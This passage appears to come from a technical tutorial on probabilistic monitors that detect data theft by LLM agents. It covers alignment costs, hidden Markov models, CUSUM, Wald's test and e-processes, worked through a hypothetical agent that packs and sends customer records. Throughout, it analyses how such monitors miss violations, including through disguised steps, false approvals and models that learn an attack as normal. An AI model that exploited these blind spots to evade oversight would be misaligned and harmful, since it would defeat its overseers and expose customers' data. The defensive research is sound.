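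Zheng and colleagues first set ε to 0.01 to imitate the earlier method. They gave every event in the loan log a random false label that was more probable than the true one, so the top label was nearly always wrong. Alignment recovered 81% of the true labels with a model built from 15 traces and 75% with a model built from 100. The larger sample probably produced a more permissive model, which ruled out fewer wrong labels. Favouring the model worked well here because the true traces came from the same process as the model, but a theft doesn't follow the model of permitted work.

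In a second test, Zheng and colleagues compared ProbCost at ε = 0.25 with the standard method and their imitation of the earlier method on three datasets. The imitation missed the most deviations, the standard method raised the most false alarms, and ProbCost had the best overall scores. However, the test counted an event as a deviation if its original label had a probability below 0.25, and they had tuned ε to that definition. The test therefore shows that ε works as a threshold, but not that ProbCost can determine what really happened.

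### Bounds without probabilities

Some classifiers can list the possible labels for an action but can't give reliable probabilities for them. *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (Pegoraro, Uysal and van der Aalst, 2020) calculates the lowest and highest alignment cost over all possible readings of a trace labelled this way. It also covers events that may not have happened and events whose order is unclear. For example, if the log records times only to the minute, an approval and an e-mail at 10:07 could have come in either order. Against the permitted path A, B, P, C, the cost is 0 if the approval came first and 2 if it came second.

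If the lowest cost is above 0, no reading of the trace complies with the rules. If the highest cost is 0, every reading complies. Otherwise, the monitor can't decide. These conclusions hold only if the true label is always among the listed ones.

The bounds count a label with a probability of 0.01 as much as one with 0.99. In Bogdanov and colleagues' tests, the lower bound fell as they made more events uncertain, because each extra label added readings of the trace that might fit better. A long session with many ambiguous actions will therefore nearly always have some compliant reading. The upper bound is also hard to compute. Pegoraro and colleagues find the lower bound with a single alignment by combining all the readings into one net, but the only method they describe for the upper bound is to check every reading. A session of 200 actions with two possible labels each has about 10⁶⁰ readings.

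### The three actions worked by hand

We align the ambiguous session with the model of permitted work and with a model of the theft, whose only path is A, B, C. The costs for A and C are 0 because their labels are certain, so the comparison depends only on the write_file call, with 0.4 for B and 0.6 for "other".

With Bogdanov and colleagues' costs, matching the call to the theft model costs f(0.4) = 0.78. In the model of permitted work, reading the call as "other" costs f(0.6) = 0.49, while reading it as B leaves the approval missing and costs 0.78 + 1 = 1.78. The optimal alignment therefore uses the model of permitted work and reads the call as "other". The table gives the results for all the methods, with natural logarithms and ε = 0.25 for ProbCost.

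| Method | Cost against the theft | Cost against permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Top label only | 2 | 0 |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| ProbCost | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Bounds | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

If the monitor uses only the top label, the session looks innocent. The probabilistic methods still rank the innocent reading first, but the theft is a close second. The bounds show only that both readings are possible.

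### How the best fit can hide a violation

Aligning a session with permitted work means finding the reading that makes the session look most compliant. Suppose the classifier is now 90% sure that the agent packed the record. With Bogdanov and colleagues' costs, reading the call as "other" costs 0.9999, and reading it as a packing with a missing approval costs 1.11. The optimal alignment therefore still treats the file as unrelated and reports no missing step. In this model, any non-zero probability of "other" gives the same result, because reading the call as "other" then costs less than 1 and a missing approval costs at least 1.

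The total of 0.9999 does give some warning, since it is almost as much as a definite violation would add. But in a session of 200 actions with ordinary uncertainty, the total is already about 10, so an operator would hardly notice the increase.

ProbCost limits the problem but doesn't remove it. A missing approval takes only one unmatched move, so the method chooses the innocent reading when the odds for it exceed ε instead of ε². At ε = 0.25, it reports the violation only if the probability of packing is above 0.8. If the classifier gives packing a calibrated probability of 0.75 in each of 100 such sessions without approval, about 75 of them contain a real violation, and the method reports none of them.

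Approvals are again the weakest point. In a long session, the search can choose whichever earlier action is easiest to read as an approval. With Bogdanov and colleagues' costs, a 1% probability of being an approval is enough, because reading the action as an approval has a cost of 1.00, while reading it as an ordinary action and leaving the approval missing has a cost of 1.01. With ProbCost at ε = 0.25, at least one action must have a probability above 20% of being an approval. As with temporal rules, taking approvals from the company's approval system is safer than letting the search infer them.

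Alignment with a model of the theft has the opposite bias, because it selects the most incriminating reading. If each action in a harmless 200-action session has a 1% chance of scoring 0.4 for A, and likewise for B and C, a monitor that keeps only top labels would never flag the session. But by the earlier calculation for three labels in order, 32% of such sessions contain a possible A, B and C in the right order. If unrelated actions carry no penalty, the alignment finds this sequence and gives it a probability of 0.4³, or 0.064.

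A threshold of 0.1 would exclude these matches and still catch a theft with one ambiguous step, which scores 0.4. It would miss a theft in which all three steps are ambiguous, and lowering the threshold to catch that theft would bring back the false alarms.

### Comparing the two fits

Since the two alignments err in opposite directions, a monitor can run both and compare them. In the original example, the ProbCost totals of 0.92 and 0.51 correspond to probabilities of 0.4 for the theft reading and 0.6 for the innocent one. These seem too close to justify either a flag or an all-clear, so it would make sense to hold the e-mail until a person has checked the file. A session that fits neither model well may contain a different kind of misconduct, or legitimate work that nobody put in the model.

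The comparison is fair only if both models account for the same actions. Otherwise, as with the Petri net's scores, penalties for the many unrelated actions in a long session would outweigh the evidence. Both models therefore need the same description of ordinary work, so that these penalties cancel out.

The penalty for an unmatched move, ε, also limits how strongly the comparison can favour the theft. When the probability of packing is 0.9, the two readings have a ratio of 9 to 1. At ε = 0.25, the packing always fits the model of permitted work with one missing approval, at a penalty of 0.25, so the ratio never rises above 4. At ε = 0.01, the limit is 100 and the comparison gives the correct ratio of 9. A small ε is therefore useful when the monitor compares two models, although it is dangerous when the monitor uses only the model of permitted work.

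An innocent explanation should also count for less if it describes something agents rarely do. *Stochastic Alignments* (Li, Polyvyanyy and Leemans, 2025) uses a process model that gives each path a probability, and lets the analyst choose how to weigh that probability against the number of unmatched moves. In its example, an auditor checks a travel-expense case in which the administration's approvals are missing. The closest path has three unmatched moves but occurs only 0.32% of the time, while a path 22 times as common has four unmatched moves. Both paths show the missing approvals, but the more common one also shows that the employee should have claimed the expenses after the trip, not during it.

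Their method assumes that the labels are certain, so a monitor would have to combine it with one of the other methods. The studies discussed here each align a trace with a single process model, and none of them tests the comparison between permitted and harmful behaviour. That comparison also considers only the most probable reading of the trace for each kind of behaviour, although many less probable readings may together have a higher probability.

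### Ruling out impossible labels

The monitor can also use knowledge of the process to correct the probabilities before any alignment. *Combining Abstract Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues, 2025) does this while a trace is still growing. A neural network gives each new event a probability for every activity. A logical reasoner then checks which activities are possible, given the event's type, the earlier events and a set of rules about order and timing. The system sets the probability of each impossible activity to zero, smooths the others slightly so that no possible activity has a probability of zero, and rescales them to add up to 1.

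Suppose the classifier gives the write_file call 0.5 for "sends data outside", 0.4 for "packs a record" and 0.1 for "other". If the tool has no network access, the first label is impossible. Removing it and rescaling the other two raises "packs a record" to 0.8 and "other" to 0.2, so "packs a record" becomes the top label.

The tests used 30,000 artificial traces of 20, 40 or 60 events, based on a process at an Italian regional agency. Each event type could belong to an average of 2.7 of the 16 activities. The reasoner raised accuracy by about 20% with one of the networks, and it helped especially when there were few training examples. But it used the same rules that had generated the traces, so the rules were complete and correct. With incomplete or wrong rules, the reasoner would help less or even remove the correct activity.

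A security monitor's rules must describe what an agent *cannot* do, not what it is forbidden to do. Suppose someone enters "no external send without an approval" as a rule of the process, and the classifier assigns 95% probability to an unapproved external e-mail. The reasoner treats that event as impossible and gives all the probability to the remaining label, "internal e-mail", so the monitor misses the violation it is supposed to find.

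### The cost of the search

Alignment can be slow, because the number of states in the synchronous product can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Zheng and colleagues report the average time per trace:

| Log | Average events per trace | Standard alignment | ProbCost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders | 5 | 0.17 s | 0.63 s |
| Daily routines | 15 | 48 s | 93 s |
| Loan applications | 25 | 356 s | 865 s |

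Taking more than 14 minutes to process 25 events is far too slow to stop an e-mail from being sent. Li and colleagues, who used different software, models and logs, needed less than 10 seconds for most of their 1,040 pairs of model and trace, and never more than 20 seconds. Fazzinga and colleagues' reasoner took about one second per event. That is roughly a thousand times as long as the neural network alone, but probably acceptable for an agent whose calls take several seconds.

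The theft model is quick to search. It has four places in a row, so for a session of 200 actions the product has only 804 states. The model of permitted work is harder to search, especially if several agents work in parallel. With five sub-agents that each have three steps, as in the earlier example, the product has about 206,000 states. An operator could therefore align the session with the theft model after every action, and with the model of permitted work only when the theft model fits fairly well.

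A complete alignment has to reach the end of the model, so a monitor that required one halfway through a session would penalize the agent for steps it hasn't had time to take. The monitor should let the path through the model of permitted work stop at any point, but still require the theft path to reach its end before flagging a completed theft.

Faster methods exist, including the one in *A Scalable and Near-Optimal Conformance Checking Approach for Long Traces* (2024). But *I Will Survive* (2022), which presents an online algorithm, notes that methods that accept a suboptimal alignment introduce an error. The error always makes the fit look worse than it is, because no alignment can fit better than the optimal one. It can therefore cause extra false alarms when the monitor uses a model of permitted work, and extra misses when it uses a model of the theft. When a monitor compares the two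 fits, the error can bias the result in either direction.

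## How can a monitor compute the probability that a behaviour is under way?

An alignment scores one reading of a session. A monitor can instead add the probabilities of all the readings that include a theft and compare the total with that of the readings that don't. The standard tool for this is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which describes a system that moves between unobserved states and produces an observation at each step. For the claims agent, the hidden state is its progress through the theft, and the observations are the classifier's labels.

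We can use the same four stages as in the Petri net: "start", "record read", "file packed" and "file sent". The model then needs three sets of numbers:

- The initial distribution gives the probability of each stage before the first action. Every session begins at "start".
- The transition probability T(i, j) is the chance that the next action takes the agent from stage i to stage j.
- The observation probability e(o | i→j) is the chance that the classifier gives that action the label o.

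(Textbooks usually attach observations to states instead of moves. The two forms are equivalent, because a state can include the action that led to it.)

Suppose the agent's next action moves it from "start" to "record read" with probability 0.05, from "record read" to "file packed" with probability 0.20, and from "file packed" to "file sent" with probability 0.30. Otherwise it does something unrelated and stays where it is. These values are far too high for real sessions, but they keep the arithmetic easy.

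We take the observation probabilities from the classifier's confusion matrix for the 1,000 hand-checked actions. A move from "record read" to "file packed" is a packing action, so the classifier labels it B with probability 0.80, C with probability 0.05, and gives it no label with probability 0.15. For an action that leaves the stage unchanged, we use the row for "other". We leave approvals out for now.

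### The forward recursion

Let α_t(j) be the probability that the classifier gives the first t labels it gave and that the agent is then at stage j. The forward recursion calculates it from the previous step:

α_t(j) = Σ_i α_{t−1}(i) · T(i, j) · e(o_t | i→j).

Dividing each α_t(j) by the sum of these values over all stages gives the probability of each stage, given the labels so far. The monitor only has to store four numbers, however long the session lasts.

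Consider a session of five actions in which the classifier misses the packing. The first label is A. Either the agent really read a restricted record, with probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, or it did something else and the label is false, with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The read therefore has a probability of 0.045/0.0545, or 83%. Repeating this calculation for each action gives:

| Action | Label | Start | Record read | File packed | File sent |
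|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the record | A | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Looks up an address | none | 19% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| 3. Packs the record | none (missed) | 22% | 73% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 4. Checks a calendar | none | 24% | 69% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5. Sends the file | C | 11% | 26% | 18% | 45% |

The strict temporal formula would miss this theft, but the HMM raises the probability of a completed theft from 0.2% to 45% at the last action. If the classifier had labelled the packing correctly, that probability would have been 94%.

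### All paths or only the best one

The Viterbi algorithm uses the same probabilities but keeps only the most probable path to each stage. These are the leading paths for the five labels:

| What the agent did | Probability (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Read the record but never packed it; C is a false label | 3.26 |
| Packed it at action 4, then sent it | 2.15 |
| Read it, then packed it at action 5; C is a wrong label for the packing | 2.04 |
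| Packed it at action 3, then sent it | 1.88 |
| Packed it at action 2, then sent it | 1.65 |
| Did nothing relevant; A and C are both false labels | 1.37 |

The best path contains no theft, so a monitor that used only that path would report none. But the three theft paths have a combined probability of 5.68, compared with 3.26 for the best path. They differ only in when the packing took place, which doesn't matter to the company. A missed label spreads the probability of a theft over many paths in this way, and a longer session has more places where the missing step could have occurred. The best path is more useful after a flag, when an investigator wants a single account of what probably happened.

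A monitor can also use later labels to revise the probabilities of earlier stages, which is called smoothing. After action 4, the probability that the agent had already packed the record was 7%. Given the C label at action 5, the probability that it had packed the record by then rises to 47%. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), which applies a two-state HMM to an LLM's reasoning, uses the forward recursion for live monitoring. It reserves smoothing and the Viterbi algorithm for offline diagnosis because those two depend on the full trace.

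The recursion can also use the classifier's scores. Suppose the classifier scores the missed packing 0.4 for B and 0.6 for "other", as in the earlier alignment example. The monitor must divide each score by the frequency of that type of action, because the score already takes that frequency into account. Packings make up 2% of the hand-checked actions and "other" 90%, so the weights are 0.4/0.02 = 20 and 0.6/0.90 = 0.67. The probability of theft after action 5 is then 93%, almost as high as with a correct label. Using the undivided scores gives only 62%.

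Both results assume that the scores are calibrated. *Belief at Risk* (2026) uses an LLM's probabilities in place of the observation probabilities, but raises them to a power η to allow for overconfidence. With η = 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 count as 3 to 1. This precaution is sensible, but someone has to choose η, preferably by comparing past scores with hand-checked labels.

### Adding a temporal rule

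So far the hidden state has been progress through one fixed sequence. More complicated rules are easier to handle if the agent and the rule are modelled separately. *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) uses an HMM to model a program's behaviour and an automaton to track a temporal rule. The recursion then computes a value for each pair (i, m), where i is the program's hidden state and m is the automaton's state. The probability that the run satisfies the rule is the total for pairs where m is an accepting state, divided by the total for all pairs.

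The algorithm was designed to handle missing events. To save computing time, a monitor may record only some of what a program does and mark the omissions in the trace with a gap symbol. At a gap, the algorithm considers every event that could have happened, weights each by its probability in the HMM, and moves the automaton accordingly. If the gap's length is unknown, the algorithm also averages over the possible lengths.

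Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Mars rover. The rule was that every command must eventually succeed, with no failure reported before it does. They generated 200 traces of 200 commands each, about half of which broke the rule, and used a program to replace 47% of the events with gaps. They chose the structure of a six-state HMM by hand, learned its probabilities from half of the traces and tested it on the other half.

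Accuracy was measured by grouping the test traces by the probability the algorithm had calculated, then comparing that probability with the share of each group that actually satisfied the rule. The average difference was 0.02. Checking the rule directly on the incomplete traces and ignoring the gaps gave an average difference of 0.31.

That result is impressive given that nearly half the events were missing, but two things made the test easier. The algorithm was given the location of every gap and the number of events it hid, which was always one, and the researchers used the original trace to assign each gap to the right command. An agent's log rarely marks its gaps. The method can allow for possible gaps after every entry, but the experiment didn't test this.

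The method also assumes that every recorded event is correct, so it handles missing events but not wrong labels. A confusion matrix can extend it. Let v be the true type of an action, e_j(v) the probability of that type in hidden state j, and c(o | v) the probability that the classifier gives it the label o. The recursion becomes

α_t(j, n) = Σ_{i, m} α_{t−1}(i, m) · T(i, j) · Σ_v e_j(v) · c(o_t | v),

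where the last sum covers only the types v that take the automaton from state m to state n. If the classifier is always right, this reduces to Stoller and colleagues' version. For a gap of one event, c is 1 for every type, because the log contains no evidence about what happened.

This makes the monitor less vulnerable to false approvals. Under the simple temporal rule, a single false approval stops the monitor from raising alarms for the rest of the session. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is a real approval, and that the classifier's hit rate for approvals is 0.95 and its false-positive rate is 0.01. An action labelled "approval" then has only about a 9% chance of being one. The automaton moves to "approved" with that probability, so the label reduces the probability of an unauthorised theft by only about a tenth.

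### Repeated weak detections

The event calculus is a logic for conditions that last. An event starts a condition, which then persists until another event ends it. Skarlatidis, Artikis and colleagues (2013), in *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus*, adapted it to uncertain detections. If a condition has probability p, and an event that would start it has probability q, the new probability is

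p + q − pq.

An event that would end the condition changes p to p(1 − q). Between events, p stays the same.

In one example, a camera system estimates the probability that two people are walking together. In the first frame, it detects one person walking with probability 0.70 and the other with probability 0.46, so the activity starts with probability 0.70 × 0.46, or 0.32. Twenty frames later, a second detection with probability 0.40 raises this to 0.59. Repeated detections raise it to about 0.8. The system then detects, with probability 0.32, that one person is walking away, which lowers the probability that they are walking together to 0.8 × 0.68, or 0.54.

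Skarlatidis and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary event calculus that discarded detections below a threshold and treated the rest as certain. They used 28 staged surveillance videos and added artificial noise. When only the detected movements were uncertain, the probabilistic version was better at recognising people meeting, walking together and fighting, because many weak detections added up. The two versions did equally well at recognising a person leaving an object behind, which depends on a single starting event.

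The probabilistic version's advantage shrank when positions and directions were uncertain too. Recognising that people were walking together then depended on six uncertain facts. If each has a probability of 0.8, their product is only 0.26, whereas the ordinary version treats all six as certain. Both versions recognised walking together poorly when the noise was strong, and the ordinary version was slightly better at recognising abandoned objects when the noise was low. Spurious detections barely affected the probabilistic version, but a single one could cause a long series of errors in the ordinary version.

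The claims agent's theft resembles the abandoned object more than the meeting, because it consists of a few one-time events. The probabilistic version should be more useful for a lasting activity, such as an agent harvesting customer records over many lookups. If a judge gives each of seven lookups a 10% chance of being part of a harvest, the combined probability is 52%.

That is correct only if the scores are calibrated and their errors are independent. If the judge misunderstands the same table seven times, its seven scores are only one piece of evidence. Skarlatidis and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which a starting event with probability 0.1 counts again at every frame until the activity's probability passes the threshold. An HMM is less prone to this because a label that is more common in harmless activity lowers the probability, whereas in the event calculus only an event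 that would end the activity lowers it.

### Predicting what the agent will do next

The same kind of model can estimate whether a theft is likely to happen soon. *ProbGuard* does this with an ordinary Markov chain, in which the states are visible to the monitor. Before deployment, it learns the chain as follows:

1. Take the conditions that appear in the safety rule, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen".
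2. Run the agent and describe each moment by which conditions are true. Each combination is one abstract state.
3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and convert the counts to probabilities.
4. Repeat until there are enough runs to meet a chosen statistical guarantee.

During a session, the monitor looks up the current state and calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

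The test on an LLM agent used GPT-4o-mini, now an old and small model, for simulated household tasks:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevents most of the useful work. Warnings seem to be a better compromise here. However, they depend on the agent's cooperation, so they would be a poor defence against an agent following an attacker's instructions.

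In a driving simulator, *ProbGuard* warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but three of the warnings came less than a second in advance. At θ = 0.5 the false-positive rate was 75%, and at 0.7 it was 100%. The usable range of thresholds was therefore narrow. The safe drives covered only six scenarios.

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, learns the model while the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain outcome. For example, an agent may choose to run a test suite, which can then pass, fail or time out. The system works in a loop:

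1. The developer defines the states and actions, and adds a logging call that reports each transition.
2. A background program updates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies.
3. At intervals, a model checker calculates quantities such as the highest probability of success or the expected number of remaining steps.
4. If a result crosses a limit, the system alerts a person or triggers an automatic response.

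In the example, a software-repair agent that has formed a hypothesis about a bug next searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. A very high expected number of steps would suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop. Koohestani describes the system as a proof of concept and gives no detection results. Learning during use lets the model adapt as the agent changes, but in a security monitor it also means that if an attacker controls the agent for long enough, the model will start to learn the attack as normal behaviour.

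In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) study leaks much like the claims agent's. Each state in their model records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Because the first two can never go down, the model implies that any agent that runs forever will eventually commit a violation. They therefore calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps, using a separate chain for each kind of task.

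On 72 test traces, their monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised 4 false alarms in 34 safe sessions. But the type of task alone predicts violations almost as well. In the full set of 357 traces, 180 of the 186 violations came from communication and data-handling tasks. Flagging every such session and no others would catch 97% of violations, with false alarms in 12% of safe sessions. The chains may still add information about timing, but the detection figures don't show that tracking the agent's actions detects violations better than knowing the type of task.

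### Uncertain behaviour and uncertain observation

These predictive monitors use probabilities for what the agent will do, but they treat its current state as known. If the classifier mislabels an action, the monitor looks up the probability for the wrong state.

In the five-action session, an ordinary Markov chain with that example's transition probabilities moves to "record read" after the label A. It stays there because it never receives the label B, and the label C causes no transition from that state. At the end of the session, it indicates that no theft has happened and gives a 6% probability of one in the next two actions. The HMM, with the same transition probabilities, gives a 45% probability that the theft has already happened.

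Dhodapkar and Pishori's states are especially sensitive to false labels because the recorded data level can only go up. With independent errors and a false-positive rate of 1%, 87% of harmless 200-action sessions would end with the wrong level, the same share that would be flagged if any single label could trigger a flag. For their own traces, which average about eight steps, the figure would be about 8%. Their test couldn't reveal such errors because the monitor and the reference labels both came from the same combination of rules and an LLM judge. The classifier can also check only which tool sent an e-mail, not what the e-mail contains.

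To account for misread states, a predictive monitor needs observation probabilities and a probability for every possible current state. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) helps LLM agents plan when they can't see their full surroundings. It uses both kinds of probability in the same kind of recursion as the HMM, except that the probabilities also depend on the agent's last action. Koohestani mentions partially observable models only as a possible way to help define states in future work.

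The monitor can then combine both kinds of uncertainty. If b_t(s) is the current probability of state s, and r_h(s) is the chance of reaching a violation from s within h actions, the overall risk is

Σ_s b_t(s) · r_h(s).

A predictive monitor already has the values of r_h, so the extra computation is small.

However, the formula can't make up for evidence that the classifier missed. If the classifier labels the packing at action 3 correctly, the formula gives a 48% chance that the theft will be complete within two more actions. If it misses the packing, the formula gives only 7%, compared with 6% from the ordinary chain. The large increase then comes when the e-mail is labelled, so the monitor would need to classify the proposed e-mail before it is sent to prevent the theft.

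### Where the probabilities come from

The observation probabilities can come from hand-checked actions, but rare action types give small samples. The hit rate of 0.80 for packing comes from 16 correct labels out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The zeros in the confusion matrix are also risky, because a read could still be labelled C even though none of the 30 sampled reads was.

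A developer can estimate the transition probabilities by counting transitions in past sessions, but treating the classifier's labels as true builds its mistakes into the model. If the agent never sends a packed file outside, but the classifier wrongly labels 2% of its actions C, the model will assign a 2% probability per action to sending such a file.

The Baum–Welch algorithm avoids this by treating the stages as hidden during learning too. It starts with guessed probabilities, uses them to estimate how often each transition occurred, recalculates the probabilities and repeats. In *Runtime verification in uncertain environment based on probabilistic model learning*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) use it to learn an HMM from a drone's past logs, then convert the HMM to a Markov chain and combine it with the automaton of a temporal rule. The algorithm can converge to a poor solution, and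 Stoller and colleagues recommend specifying in advance which transitions are impossible.

No learning method can determine how often thefts occur from logs that contain none. Simple counting would give the move from "file packed" to "file sent" a probability of zero, so the monitor would never report a theft, whatever the labels. *ProbGuard* avoids zeros by adding 1 to the count of every possible transition. If the logs contain 98 actions from "file packed" and no sends, the estimated probability of a send becomes 1 in 100. With 998 actions, it becomes 1 in 1,000, so the estimate mostly reflects how many harmless sessions the developer collected.

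The statistical guarantee is also loose for rare events. *ProbGuard*'s analysis allows an error of 0.1 in the probability of a violation, which is 100 times a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Even that accuracy would require at least 530 traces for the household tasks, but the experiments used 30 per task. The guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of states.

Wrong values can change the result a great deal. The table shows how the probability of theft after the five-action session, with its missed packing label, depends on the assumptions:

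| Assumption | Probability of theft |
|---|---|
| Original values | 45% |
| A packed file goes out with probability 0.03 per action, not 0.30 | 10% |
| Unrelated actions get the label C 5% of the time, not 2% | 29% |
| Packings get no label 60% of the time, not 15% | 74% |
| Only 1 session in 1,000 can lead to a theft | 0.06% |

The third row could describe a company whose agents often write to outside lawyers, and the fourth could describe an attacker who disguises the packing. A monitor that kept the original values would report 45% in every case.

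The last row corrects the unrealistic transition probabilities. If they applied to every session, more than 99.9% of 200-action sessions would end in theft. To include the base rate, the monitor can add a second set of stages for harmless sessions, in which the agent may read restricted records but never packs them. The model starts in this set with probability 0.999. Even if the classifier then labels all three steps of the theft correctly, the probability of theft is only 9%. This probability could rise with more accurate labels, a link between the three actions (such as a shared file name), or further evidence from the session whose errors are independent of the earlier ones.

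## When is the accumulated evidence strong enough to raise a flag?

After each action, a hidden-state model gives the probability of a theft, but the operator still has to choose the probability at which the monitor raises a flag. A threshold that suits a single check is too low when the monitor checks after every action, because a harmless session has many chances to exceed it.

Suppose the monitor counts "sends data outside" labels in harmless sessions of 200 actions, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 and independent errors. By the end, 1.6% of sessions have at least six such labels and 0.4% have at least seven. An operator who checks only at the end and accepts 1% false alarms can therefore set the limit at seven. Checking after every action requires lower limits early on, such as one label at the first action, two up to action 15, and three up to action 44. At most 1% of harmless sessions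 are at or above the limit at any given action, but about 4% reach it at some point in the 200 actions, and that share would approach 100% if sessions never ended.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which he developed for quality control in factories, allows for repeated checks. It compares two explanations of a series of observations and keeps a running total of the evidence. Each observation adds the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which has the same effect as multiplying the ratios. With a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, the steps are:

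- with the label, ln(0.95/0.01) = +4.55
- without the label, ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99

The test stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. For a false-alarm target α and a miss target β, Wald's limits are approximately

upper = ln((1 − β)/α), lower = ln(β/(1 − α)).

With a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a target miss rate of 5%, the thresholds are 6.86 and −3.0. Two labels in a row bring the total to 9.11, so the monitor raises a flag. Two actions without a label bring it to −5.97, so the monitor clears the session and stops checking. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

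These steps assume that a session's actions are either all harmful or all harmless. That assumption suits a factory inspector sampling from a batch that is good or bad throughout, but it doesn't suit the claims agent. The test clears 98% of harmless sessions after two actions, and it would clear a session with a theft at action 100 just as quickly. Removing the lower limit doesn't help much, because after 100 ordinary actions the total is about −290, and the monitor would need about 65 "harmful" labels in a row to raise a flag.

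A more realistic alternative hypothesis is that 5% of the actions are part of the behaviour. Each action then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.057 of being labelled, compared with 0.01 in a harmless session. A label now adds ln(0.057/0.01) = 1.74, and its absence subtracts only 0.049. The test no longer clears a session after a few quiet actions, but it takes about 120 actions on average to detect the behaviour. It still can't detect a three-step theft, because three labels add at most 5.22, which is below the threshold. Detecting one requires evidence from the order of the steps and the data they share, as in the hidden-state model.

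### A behaviour that begins midway

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", uses the same steps as Wald's test but never lets the total fall below zero. If z is the step for the latest action,

S = max(0, previous S + z),

and the monitor raises a flag when S reaches a limit h. As *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to adding up the evidence from every possible starting point and keeping the largest total. Ordinary actions early in the session therefore can't hide a behaviour that begins later. The last time the total was at zero also gives an estimate of when the behaviour began, which *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes as a standard way to trace a change back to its start.

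In this example, an attacker takes over the claims agent halfway through a session and makes it send customer records outside with every call. The table uses the original steps of +4.55 and −2.99 and assumes independent errors.

| Limit h | Average delay after the takeover | Average time to a false alarm | Harmless 200-action sessions with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 actions | 100 actions | 87% |
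| 6.86 | 2.2 actions | about 10,000 actions | 2.0% |
| 11 | 3.3 actions | about 1,000,000 actions | 0.02% |

Each extra action of delay makes false alarms about a hundred times rarer. The limit of 6.86, which Wald's test uses for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, gives CUSUM a 2% rate because CUSUM keeps restarting and so has many more chances to reach the limit. If only 5% of the actions after the takeover are harmful, CUSUM needs more than 100 actions on average to reach 6.86, even with steps that suit that case. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because any detector with a given false-alarm rate has a theoretical minimum delay, which CUSUM approaches as false alarms become rarer (*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, 2026).

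CUSUM can also add up risk scores. *SafeDream* (2026) detects attempts to talk a chatbot into unsafe answers over several turns. It converts each turn's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. If that average corresponds to a risk of 5%, a turn with a risk of 20% adds 1.56 to the total. Four such turns add 6.2, although none of them looks alarming by itself.

If the monitor subtracts exactly the average harmless score from each new score, the running total has no tendency to fall in a harmless conversation. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, warns that the total can drift over the limit by chance, and recommends subtracting slightly more than the average. This matters more for agents than for chatbots because the drift tends to grow with the number of actions. After 200 actions, a total with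 no downward tendency is typically more than ten times as large as the usual variation in a single score.

The steps also have to suit the system being monitored. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to tool-using agents and compares each run with a model of healthy runs. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini to detect declining answers in long conversations. Without refitting, the rule found only 6 of 18 declines in Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 in Gemma 3 12B. A company that replaces its agent's model should therefore expect to set the limit again.

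### A bound for sessions of any length

CUSUM controls the average time to a false alarm, so it will raise one in a long enough session. An e-process instead limits the chance of ever flagging a harmless session, however long it lasts.

An e-process is like a series of bets against the claim that the session is harmless. The monitor starts with $1 and bets all its money on each action. A label multiplies the money by 0.95/0.01 = 95, and no label multiplies it by 0.05/0.99 = 0.0505. In a harmless session the average multiplier is 0.01 × 95 + 0.99 × 0.0505 = 1, so the bets gain nothing on average, and a large balance is evidence of harm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) defines an e-process as a quantity M that is never negative and whose expected value when monitoring stops is at most 1 in a harmless session, whatever the stopping rule.

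Ville's inequality then gives, for harmless sessions,

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The bound from Ville's inequality holds at every moment at once, so the monitor can check after each action. Markov's inequality, a simpler result, gives the same bound only for one moment chosen in advance. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1%, the monitor raises a flag when the money reaches $1,000.

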